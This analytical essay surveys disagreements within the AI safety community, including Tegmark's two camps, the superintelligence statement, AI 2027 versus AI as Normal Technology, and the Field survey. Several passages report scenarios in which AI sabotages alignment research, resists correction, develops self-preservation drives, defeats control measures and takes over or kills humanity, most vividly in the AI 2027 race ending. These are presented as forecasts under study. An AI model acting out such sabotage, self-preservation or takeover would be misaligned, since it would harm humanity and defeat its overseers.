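In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, a LessWrong post, Tegmark (2025) wrote that people who identify with the AI safety community had increasingly split into two camps over a single question, whether to race to superintelligence. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members typically argue that superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation, China or "Moloch" (the community's nickname for competition that drives everyone toward a result nobody wants), so it is better for their own company or country to build it first. Camp B says "don't race", typically because its members think superintelligence would be uncontrollable or would lead to tyranny, human disempowerment or extinction.

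Tegmark drew the line because people often asked him whether he was "a boomer or a doomer". He found that most people, including top decision-makers, thought one was either for AI or against it, and did not realize that some of those who warn about superintelligence are trying to build it. In his account, Camp A tends to favor voluntary commitments and corporate self-regulation, while Camp B tends to favor binding safety standards like those for medicines, which a company can't sell until independent experts have approved them. Such standards would allow powerful, controllable AI tools but rule out superintelligence until somebody could show that it met them. He noted that people disagree about whether that is possible.

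Camp A's typical argument combines a forecast (someone will build superintelligence), a recommendation (race) and a loyalty (our side should win). A person can accept the forecast without accepting the rest. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, said people cannot prevent superintelligence but should delay it until 2040. The group shares Camp A's forecast, but its aim is much closer to Camp B's. Amodei, who wants a coordinated slowdown but not a halt, is also hard to place in either camp.

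Tegmark reported the correlation with policy from experience and gave no figures. It is plausible, because someone who thinks a race is unavoidable has less reason to want rules that slow one competitor. But there are prominent exceptions. Tegmark's Camp A appears to include Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, backed political committees in 2026 that wanted binding rules for the leading AI developers. A reader who guessed Anthropic's stance on regulation from the camp would have been wrong. A correlation can hold despite some exceptions, though, and Anthropic may have changed its position after 2025.

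### The superintelligence statement as a test

Tegmark's evidence for the split was a petition that the Future of Life Institute released on October 22, 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions were met: scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and the plan had "strong public buy-in".

Tegmark contrasted the 2025 statement with one from May 2023, in which the Center for AI Safety said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People from both camps signed the 2023 statement, including Amodei, Altman and Hassabis. Tegmark invited the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies to sign the 2025 statement, which he said "conveniently separates the two groups", and none did.

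It separated the chief executives from many of the scientists who had signed with them in 2023, but it is a much poorer test for ordinary researchers, as Tegmark partly acknowledged. Someone at a top AI company had told him they would sign if they didn't fear the effect on their career. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* also reported signatures from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so a researcher's employer doesn't reliably show their camp either.

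Some people declined to sign because of the wording. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, had coauthored a 2022 essay that Aaronson welcomed as a version of Reform alignment. He replied to Tegmark that he wanted thoughtful regulation but found the statement too vague to act on. He wrote that nobody had an agreed definition of superintelligence or a way to distinguish working on it from working on AI in general. He also expected a prohibition to drive companies or nations to develop it in secret, which he thought would be terrible for safety. He encouraged colleagues who agreed with the statement to sign it and said he did not believe they would suffer for it, though he conceded that nobody could guarantee this absolutely.

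A second commenter had signed the 2023 statement and would happily have signed the new one if its only condition had been scientific consensus. The commenter objected to the condition requiring public buy-in, writing that smallpox vaccines, seatbelts and unleaded gasoline had all been unpopular but were clearly good. Others replied that buy-in need not mean a referendum. It would be a mistake to count this person in Camp A because of the missing signature, since the dispute was about democracy and the commenter accepted the part of the statement that concerned safety.

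Dean Ball, a policy analyst and one of the statement's main critics, had another objection. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball said he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply said humanity should never build superintelligence. He objected mainly to banning it until someone proved it safe, because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under such a ban. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had signed the statement and assumed the condition was there to make it more acceptable to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would in fact have stayed silent.

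*AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, another LessWrong post, was harsher on the executives. Elon Musk, Hassabis and Amodei had each said that they would slow down if they could, or that they wished for more time, and the post called their certainty that coordination could never happen "an awfully convenient belief". A commenter suggested, more charitably, that people dislike calling for things they consider unlikely, and that someone who calls for a collective halt while continuing to build looks like a hypocrite. Both explanations could be true of the same executive. Amodei, however, doesn't want a halt, which may be enough to explain why he didn't sign, and on that point his missing signature represents his view fairly.

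Knowing that someone signed is not very informative either. Mowshowitz had refused to sign the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but he signed this statement because he read it as a narrow request not to build superintelligence under present conditions. He noted that its loudest critics didn't expect superintelligence within the next few years, and that if they were right, a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development during that time. So someone who thinks superintelligence is far off could sign without asking anyone to change course soon. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, signed but would have written a different statement. TsviBT, one of the most combative commenters on Tegmark's post, hesitated before signing because the text seemed too permissive, as if superhuman AI would be fine once scientists and the public approved.

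The petition therefore leaves out people who want binding rules, or who fear for their jobs, and groups together people who would disagree about when to lift the ban. It would have worked better if signers and refusers had also said whether they accepted the safety condition, whether they accepted the public condition, and whether they would support a halt only if every country joined.

### People who wanted both

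A commenter who replied to Tegmark was "annoyed" that he and others didn't seem to understand the commenter's position. The commenter thought that people should try for global coordination and also invest in safety in case the race continues, and that a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop unilaterally. Someone with this view sides with Camp B on what the world should do and is closer to Camp A on what a single company should do. The view is mixed, with a definite answer to each question, and describing it as halfway between the camps would lose most of its content.

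Small polls suggest that this sort of answer is common. In a LessWrong poll of about 30 people, summarized by a commenter on Tegmark's post, an immediate global pause had the strongest support and a unilateral pause had almost none. Respondents also strongly opposed never building AGI. In a companion poll of effective altruists, with 39 votes, 26% wanted some form of pause now, 21% wanted one if a particular event happened or a threshold was reached, and 31% preferred other regulation. Only 13% wanted AGI never to exist, and 5% wanted to accelerate AI in a safe American lab. The respondents were self-selected and included no large donors, so the polls are weak evidence about the views of the people who control the money. They do suggest that the condition "if everyone stops", which Tegmark's question omits, matters to many people.

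Another commenter proposed three groups. Group A thinks stopping the race is nearly impossible, so it focuses on making superintelligence safe. Group B thinks safety is nearly impossible under race conditions, so it focuses on stopping the race. Group C is deeply uncertain about both and wants both strategies to get enough resources. This is an improvement because it separates how tractable alignment is from how tractable coordination is. It also leaves room for a fourth position, which one reader called "camp D[oomer]". That reader thought humanity could neither stop nor control superintelligence, but still considered work on both worthwhile.

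TsviBT answered, "C is fake, it's part of A", and then called Group A fake too, a way of making unsafe work look respectable. In the long argument that followed, he narrowed his claim to camps, which he described as gaining and directing money, jobs and reputation more or less as a unit. He guessed that almost nobody currently met the conditions for being treated as a genuine member of Group C when, for example, someone was allocating funds, but he added that he could be wrong.

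A third participant offered their own record as a test case. They had spent time and money promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares that argues for a halt, and had also done alignment research that mostly assumed no halt would come. TsviBT was a bit more inclined to believe this person was sincere but wanted to know how they behaved where power was at stake, such as in hiring advice or funding decisions. When he asked for prominent examples of Group C, his main opponent pointed to staff at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), whose grants had funded both technical safety work and geopolitical efforts that might lead to agreements.

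TsviBT was right that stating a belief takes little effort. If someone claims to support a halt but never does anything for one when it would require a sacrifice, outsiders have little reason to count them as a supporter. But he used "fake" for at least two different things, a belief that people don't really hold and a belief that has no powerful backers. The person who promoted the book while doing alignment research is good evidence that some people do hold the belief, but not that it has powerful backers. A journalist describing what researchers think should include such people, though a campaigner working out who could deliver a treaty might reasonably leave them out.

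### Plan 1 and Plan 2

Within two days of Tegmark's post, *Plan 1 and Plan 2* recast the two camps as two plans. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build aligned superintelligence later, when it is safer. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. People choose between them largely by judging which is more likely to work, and supporters of one can still hope the other succeeds.

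The post's author was pessimistic about alignment and thought Plan 2 got far more money than Plan 1. An optimist who thinks Plan 2 is four times as likely to succeed could still do more good by giving the next dollar to Plan 1, if Plan 2 already has a hundred times the funding and the best opportunities get funded first. One commenter argued more generally that the choice should depend more on which plan people neglect than on which they expect to succeed. If so, a researcher's choice of work doesn't reliably show what they believe.

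*Plan 1 and Plan 2* also divides people by motive. "Type 2" people sincerely want to help and have ended up working on Plan 2. "Type 3" people want status and have convinced themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they will do it most safely. The two types blend into each other and often work in the same places, so Type 2 people become reluctant to support a halt in public. This is a reasonable hypothesis about social pressure, but it requires readers to judge strangers' motives. One commenter doubted that anyone was sincerely Type 2. Another had talked to several people who seemed to be, and found that when they heard the whole argument for pessimism step by step, they understood it but didn't accept some of the steps.

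The plans are compatible as goals, but working on one can sometimes damage the other. A researcher who works only on Plan 2 may lead the public to conclude that the danger is manageable. One commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argued that companies that want to race can point to the safety experts and ask why they aren't calling for a halt. Another saw a more direct conflict, because people who have given up on stopping the race and are optimistic about alignment may want to get ahead in it. How often work on Plan 2 damages Plan 1 probably depends on whether Plan 2 researchers say publicly that they would prefer Plan 1.

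The most useful comment in the thread replaced the camps with questions under two headings. "How Hard is Success?" covered whether capable AI would resist correction, whether a FOOM was likely, and how advanced a system would have to be before it could frighten governments into cooperating or give them new tools to cooperate. "How Bad is Failure?" covered whether an AI that took over might be nice enough to leave people something, and whether it might itself have moral value. The commenter knew the pessimists' arguments on all five questions but was at most about 75% confident in any of them.

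If the pessimistic case needed all five answers and they were independent, someone who was 75% sure of each would give the whole case a probability of only 24%. The case may not need all five, and the answers are probably related, so the right figure would be higher. But a person can lean toward the pessimists on every question and still be unsure whether to join them. The same commenter listed reasons to hesitate about a pause, including political instability, people misusing AI, and a bureaucracy that stifles sensible research. Sorting this commenter into Camp A or Camp B would hide the uncertainty that explains this hesitation.

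### The case for naming the sides

Tegmark's defenders made a good argument that a single label can mislead as badly as two. One of them described the AI safety community as a "conflationary alliance", a group held together by a term that its members understand differently. Some members want to prevent the creation of superintelligence, at least for now, and others want to create it. A legislator who hears only that both groups belong to the AI safety community may take advice from one, believing that it represents the other.

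TsviBT objected to treating Camp A's position as another nuanced view, and compared its holders to the statisticians who once disputed that smoking caused cancer. The comparison holds only if the evidence on superintelligence is about as strong as the evidence on tobacco became, which the other side denies. But part of his point does not depend on that, because a company building a dangerous technology affects other people through its actions, and a description of only its opinions leaves those actions out.

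A coarse label can also be good enough for a particular decision. Raemon, a LessWrong commenter who thought Tegmark had identified a real disagreement, objected that Camp B lumps together people who would never build superintelligence and people who would build it once it was safe. Others replied that both groups recommend almost the same thing today. PauseAI and Stop AI, two campaign groups, may disagree about what to do after a moratorium, but both want one first. Camp B is therefore a sensible category for counting likely supporters of a moratorium, but a poor one for questions about when the moratorium should end.

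### Do labels create the groups they name?

Raemon's larger worry was "reifying the groups more into existence". He objected to asking readers in the title which side they were on, but would have had no complaint about describing an important disagreement and asking people what they thought. Another commenter agreed, arguing that two incompatible strategies don't prove that there are two groups. On this view, the community consists of confused people facing a hard problem, many of whom could still change their minds, and assigning them to a team makes it harder for them to do so.

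Readers suggested a few ways this might happen. The reader who had scored six to two on Aaronson's list thought that naming two typical positions would pull people toward the nearer one, even without any tribal feeling, because a familiar position comes to mind more easily. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* predicts a social effect, with Type 2 people who hear "which side are you on?" moving closer to their Type 3 colleagues and further from the pessimists. Several people in Tegmark's thread cited climate change in the United States, where party identity hardened opinions even as the evidence grew. One reader objected that climate policy has advanced in many countries anyway and that an American example may not apply to an international problem. The objection is fair, and the climate analogy is weak evidence here.

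Commenters in the thread immediately announced that they were in Camp A or Camp B, and one wrote as "a Camp A denizen". Many of them qualified the label as they did so. One belonged to a part of Camp A that wanted a larger share of resources spent on safety. A member of PauseAI joked about having pitched a tent and then found that Camp B had formed nearby, which suggests that they held the opinion before the label existed. Another commenter, rife, chose Camp A because the only safe path was "mutual cooperation rather than control". This confused a reader who took it to mean cooperation between nations, which sounded like Camp B, but rife meant cooperation between humans and AI systems. Adopting a label is therefore poor evidence that a person holds the beliefs that go with it.

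Tegmark said the community had already split before he wrote, and his critics said he was widening the split. Both could be right, and checking would take measurements from before and after he wrote. A researcher could ask the same people separate questions at intervals, such as whether they support a global halt, whether a careful company should stop on its own, and how likely alignment is to succeed. A survey of 59 leaders in AI safety gives some evidence of differences within the community, but a single survey can't show whether a label caused them.

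If the labels create groups, people who encounter the labels should start giving more strongly correlated answers to different questions, and fewer of them should hold mixed views, even when nothing new has been learned about AI. For example, supporters of a halt who had no objection to alignment research at companies might turn against it. If the labels only describe existing groups, more people should use the labels, but their answers should stay about as correlated as before.

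An experiment would test Raemon's worry more clearly than comparing surveys from before and after October 2025. The post, the statement and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares all appeared within about two months, so a survey comparison alone couldn't show which of them had changed any minds. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about the dispute as two camps, as two plans or as a list of open questions, then ask everyone about a matter that none of the texts mentioned. If the people who read about camps gave more polarized answers, and still did so some months later, that would be good evidence for Raemon's worry.

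## Opposed forecasters who agree on much: AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In April 2025, two small teams published forecasts that many readers came to treat as opposite poles of the AI debate. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), tells a month-by-month story in which AI surpasses people at all cognitive work by the end of 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills nearly everyone in 2030. Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected AI's effects to spread gradually.

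A journalist could easily have assigned each team to a camp, but later that year authors from both teams signed a list of eleven things they agreed on.

### The AI 2027 scenario

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. In early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI's help, and in January 2027 a new model triples the pace. Lifland summarized the rest in an interview with Filan (2026) on the AI safety podcast AXRP. China steals OpenBrain's model, which tightens the race. Within about a year of automating all coding, the AI systems have improved themselves into superintelligence. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment research, someone leaks a memo to the press, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

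In the "race" ending of AI 2027, the company continues development. Each generation of AI trains the next to share its goals, and robots build factories that build more robots. By 2030 the AI can survive without people and kills them with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company uses its lead of a few months to switch to a safer design, which works.

The authors held these views less firmly than the story suggests. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI to arrive (their *mode*), but their *medians*, the dates by which they thought it had an even chance of arriving, were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Larsen. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it readable, told readers in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, to think of it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

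AI 2027 bases its takeoff forecast on the familiar feedback loop in AI research but accepts that the loop runs into limits. For example, if human researchers would run out of improvements after five to ten years, AI that speeds up research a hundredfold would run out after 18 to 37 days. How far the loop takes AI depends on how many improvements remain to be found and how fast AI finds them. The authors' rough median guess was that AI would take about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating everyone at everything, but they thought it could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, in anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

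Lifland was even more doubtful. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), he gave a 30% chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance of doing so in under three years. So Lifland, one of *AI 2027*'s main authors, thought a takeoff as fast as the one in that scenario was less likely than not.

The AI 2027 team is more pessimistic about solving the political problems than the technical ones. Lifland told Filan that the team had tried to write a good ending that would still work if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment. They gave up because they couldn't think of a realistic geopolitical situation that would allow more time. But when a commenter asked about P(doom), one team member replied that technical news over the past few years had been good on average, and that there was a decent chance of building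 honest, roughly human-level AI researchers that could solve the rest of the problem. The same person agreed with a reader that this made the team less pessimistic about alignment than MIRI.

Lifland also thinks there is a less than 50% chance that a misaligned AI in control of the world would kill everyone, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. A reader who had seen only the race ending would probably guess a much higher probability.

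The scenario contains no policy recommendation. Its authors said explicitly that they were trying to predict, and they left their advice for a sequel.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on the gap between inventing a technology and changing the world with it. Narayanan's slides on their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide this process into several steps. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. A few people adopt the product early, perhaps to make simple apps for themselves, and eventually everyone else reorganizes their habits and institutions around it. In their view, a breakthrough in methods does little to speed up this final step.

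Narayanan and Kapoor call even technologies as important as electricity and the internet "normal," in a passage quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to their essay. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. On policy, they favor resilience, meaning a society that can absorb accidents and attacks, and they oppose drastic interventions designed for a superintelligence that may never exist.

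The AI 2027 team replied with AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which lists six of the essay's theses that they reject:

- Advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists.
- Strict "speed limits" constrain AI progress.
- Superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible.
- People can manage the risk by controlling AI systems, without aligning them.
- Policymakers can set "speculative" risks apart and give them low priority.
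- Nobody should prepare for risks that are not immediate enough.

The first three are about timelines and takeoff, the fourth is about tractability and the last two are about policy, so on paper the two teams disagreed about all of these topics.

### Eleven points of agreement

In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. According to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, failed to find any. Carlini then drafted a list of agreements, and Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor edited it until they were all satisfied.

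Much of the list depends on the term "strong AGI". The authors define it as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can therefore do virtually everything people do, but faster and cheaper. They also note a disagreement alongside eight of the eleven points.

| Subject | What both teams accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It is a normal technology that takes over one task at a time | How long this period will last |
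| Strong AGI within ten years | It would not be normal at all | Whether it is likely |
| Benchmarks | AI may beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much a high score shows about doing the job |
| Everyday tasks | AI may still bungle a flight booking in 2029 | Whether a fix takes five to ten years or much longer |
| Overall importance | At least as great as the internet's | Whether something far greater follows quickly |
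| Alignment | Unsolved, so nobody should rely on it alone | Whether other controls could hold a superhuman AI |
| Critical systems | Today's AI should not run them by itself | Whether people might hand some over later |
| AI that automates AI research | Doing this in secret would be dangerous | Whether it would cause an intelligence explosion |

The other three points are that companies should face transparency rules and independent audits, that governments need their own technical experts, and that the spread of AI products through the economy is generally good.

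Some of this agreement is weaker than it looks. Both teams said that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but their timelines differ by decades. Kokotajlo's median was then 2030, so he could only just accept the statement, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. In several other forecasts, the teams say only that something is "possible", which is easy to agree with.

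The policy points are more substantial because mandatory disclosure, outside auditors and whistleblower protection are proposals for laws. A legislator could adopt all three without deciding which team's forecast for 2035 is right.

### Where the disagreement lies

Of the four questions, the two teams disagree most about takeoff. Both accept that when AI automates one part of a process, another part becomes the bottleneck. They disagree about what happens when AI automates all of AI research. Kokotajlo and his coauthors think each improvement then speeds up the next. Narayanan and Kapoor think the remaining bottlenecks are outside the laboratory. In their view, nobody can build strong AGI just by scaling up a language model, because strong AGI would require a long exchange with the real world, which would limit the speed of progress however capable the software became.

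The other disagreements mostly follow from this one. If the loop works, strong AGI could come soon after AI researchers become obsolete, so timelines shorten. Controls adequate for today's systems would have to restrain something far more capable within months, so alignment becomes essential. Delaying AI research looks much more attractive to someone who expects an explosion than to someone who expects decades of useful products. According to Asterisk, AI 2027 agrees that control mechanisms help with weaker systems; it expects them to fail only as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

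Narayanan and Kapoor have also written that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI systems achieved recursive self-improvement. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* recalled Narayanan saying in an interview that he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

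### Revisions in 2026

The AI 2027 team changed its dates several times in 2026, in both directions. In January, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with events and estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By April the trend had turned. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. (This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.)

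In August, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the real pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. Starting with that update, the team estimated its dates on the assumption that AI developers would go as fast as was technically feasible. The new dates are not quite predictions of what will happen, since a government might step in, and comparing them with the team's older dates requires some care.

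The largest change came on November 10. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All the authors now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human team working without AI.

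The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. This is close to the joint list's definition of strong AGI. At least some of them could therefore no longer sign the statement, agreed about a year earlier, that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, unless they added "if somebody slows it down".

Karthik Tadepalli, who had published a largely favorable explanation of METR's findings, thought people were drawing conclusions too quickly. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that faster AI research is evidence only about the automation of AI research. People with long timelines usually doubt the next step, from superhuman AI researchers to AI that excels at everything, because progress in other fields may need data from those fields. METR did not study that step.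 Tadepalli found this data bottleneck plausible but had not examined it closely enough to take a firm position.

This seems right, though limited, and it also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor. METR's estimate is some evidence that AI is getting closer to recursive self-improvement, the condition they named. It does little to show whether their external bottlenecks would hold if AI met that condition. Narayanan and Kapoor, who were expanding the essay into a book due in 2027, don't give medians as the other team does, so it is harder to see how far such evidence moves them.

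The AI 2027 team also adopted a policy in July, proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments together delay it by roughly ten years. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, they use a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions and spend the decade solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. In this scenario, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, and Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably not consider even this slowdown normal.

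### One person's range of dates

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of when AI might destroy humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that he and his coauthors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence.

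The AI Futures Project objected to this kind of coverage in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Articles in the Guardian and elsewhere had compared the old mode with a new median. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its median is later than its mode, so this comparison suggests a delay even if nobody has changed their mind. Some articles had also presented the output of a model running on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's opinion. Kokotajlo's median did move by two or three years, but the headlines suggested that a confident prediction had failed.

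In December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to fully replace a company's programmers by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The early end of that range is the AI 2027 scenario. The late end leaves a 10% chance that AI still can't do this in 2085, which is later than the 50 years for which Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep an edge in many jobs. Lifland took both possibilities seriously, so his view was uncertain rather than intermediate. Reporting only the 2032 midpoint would make him seem like a moderate who expected steady progress.

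Kokotajlo's uncertainty also spans views usually assigned to different camps. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview after the scenario came out, he gave a median of 2029 but put 10% to 20% on AI progress reaching a long plateau. His median has moved a great deal over the years, from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November and 2027 at the end of 2022. It then moved later, to December 2030, before moving earlier again.

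Lifland told Filan that his medians were about 2032 for the automated coder and 2035 for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. His median for the takeoff between them was only about 1.25 years, not three. Both forecasts have long tails, so subtracting one median date from the other doesn't give the median time between them.

### Christiano, Erdil and Patel

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, wrote what became the standard case for a slow takeoff, as Yudkowsky did for a fast one. In June 2022 he published a long list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of disempowering humanity, and that the world might respond badly even if most people saw the danger. He disagreed that doom was likely to follow suddenly from a single failure, and he thought researchers could learn more from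 weaker systems than Yudkowsky allowed. His takeoff was slow only compared with Yudkowsky's, since he expected AI to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognizable in years, or conceivably months.

Christiano's view in 2022 was therefore mixed, and the label "slow takeoff" would have made most people think he was calmer than he was. By November 2026, the label would have misled them badly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported that Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon, thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, and wanted a pause until alignment and security were much better.

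Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, fits neither camp. Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast popular among AI researchers, brought him together with Kokotajlo on November 27 for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* and found that they agreed on more than expected. Patel opened by describing Kokotajlo as someone who believed AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo immediately said this was not his view. He thought that unless the companies slowed down substantially, people would probably lose control and misaligned AIs would be in charge.

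Erdil said the main disagreement was about the "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in AI research that runs on a fixed stock of chips and real-world data. If the loop runs long enough before fizzling out, it might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree on the same question about takeoff, but Erdil answered it with a probability.

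Although Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040, sounds like a skeptic's, he and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge and that society needed a workable plan for superintelligence on either number. They also agreed that America should stop antagonizing China if a global treaty was going to be needed. Erdil still thought it was too early to pause AI development. A one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion within three years is easily enough to justify preparing for one, but someone who worries about stopping too soon can reasonably think it is not enough to justify a halt.

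Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a "middle ground" between their view and *AI 2027* is hard to find. If each view is a connected set of assumptions about what limits progress, picking half of each may well produce a muddled view. Erdil's position avoids this problem because he is unsure which mechanism is right, rather than averaging the two. He leans toward the slower one.

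Different dates for human-level AI can also hide agreement about the evidence. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks. But someone can expect fast gains and still have long timelines if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. Epoch AI names this view of benchmarks as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, the startup that Erdil cofounded.

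Patel's own change of view shows why a label needs a date. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On November 13, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. A reporter who had labeled him "long timelines" in the spring would have had to change the label by winter, and readers could not have known from the label alone that it was out of date.

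In the table, a blank cell means that the statements described above give no clear answer.

| Person and date | Timelines | Takeoff | Tractability | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027 | Probably a large acceleration after that | People probably lose control unless companies slow down | A US–China deal to delay superintelligence |
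| Lifland, August to November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Median of two years from automated coding to superintelligence, with a long tail | A few months' delay may not be enough to solve alignment | A US–China deal to delay superintelligence |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | No strong AGI soon; people still better at many jobs for 50 years | Gradual, with limits set by the outside world | Alignment unsolved, but other controls help | Resilience, transparency and audits |
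| Christiano, 2022 | | Years, possibly months | Hard, but less hopeless than Yudkowsky believes | |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months | Very rapid | Alignment and security not yet good enough | Pause |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Median of 2040 for full automation | 10% to 20% chance of a software-only singularity within three years | | Too early to pause; stop antagonizing China if a treaty is needed |
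| Patel, earlier in 2026 | Superintelligence at least most of a decade away | | | |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030 | | | |

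## A survey of 111 AI experts that reported two worldviews

Most of the people discussed so far are well known and have published their views at length, but a survey can ask the same questions of less prominent researchers. In 2025 Severin Field published a survey of 111 AI experts that seems to support the two-camp picture. Field concluded that experts cluster around two views of AI, either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent.

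If Field is right, people with mixed views may be common among famous participants in the debate but rare in the field overall. But the survey is much better evidence that certain beliefs tend to go together than that experts fall into two groups.

### What Field asked

Field sent 1,090 invitations and estimated a response rate of about 10%. The rate is uncertain because Field could calculate it only for people who heard about the survey by email. Participants needed either a master's-level understanding of machine learning or at least a year of relevant work. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and reported how well they knew several terms from AI safety. They also chose among options for when humanity should build AGI. Each then read a short text and rated some of the statements again.

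Field built the two worldviews from a few of the statements. The tool view includes the statements that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. The agent view includes the statements that sufficiently advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

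These are different kinds of claim. The one about AIs having goals is a forecast about the technology, and the one about an off switch always working is close to what this reference calls tractability. The answer to whether people overstate the risks depends on which people the respondent has in mind, and whether researchers should be concerned is a question about professional duty. None of the five involves estimating a date, a takeoff speed or a probability of catastrophe.

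Another of the nine statements, "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", comes closest to a question about timelines, but it measures them poorly. Someone who expects AGI in three years will probably disagree with it, and so will someone who expects AGI in 60 years but thinks preparation should start now. Field also uses "timeline preferences" for the question about when to build AGI. Its answers are policy preferences, and someone who wants AGI never to exist may still expect it by 2030.

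### People who agreed with both sides

Field reports that 77% of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Because these figures add up to 120%, at least 20% of participants, or about 22 people, must have agreed with both statements, one from each worldview, if the same people answered both questions. That minimum is nearly half of the participants who thought the risks were overstated.

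A researcher can consistently agree with both statements. They might think that the most publicized warnings are exaggerated and that a 3% chance of catastrophe still deserves serious work. Their view of the size of the risk is intermediate, and it looks mixed only because Field assigned the two statements to opposite worldviews.

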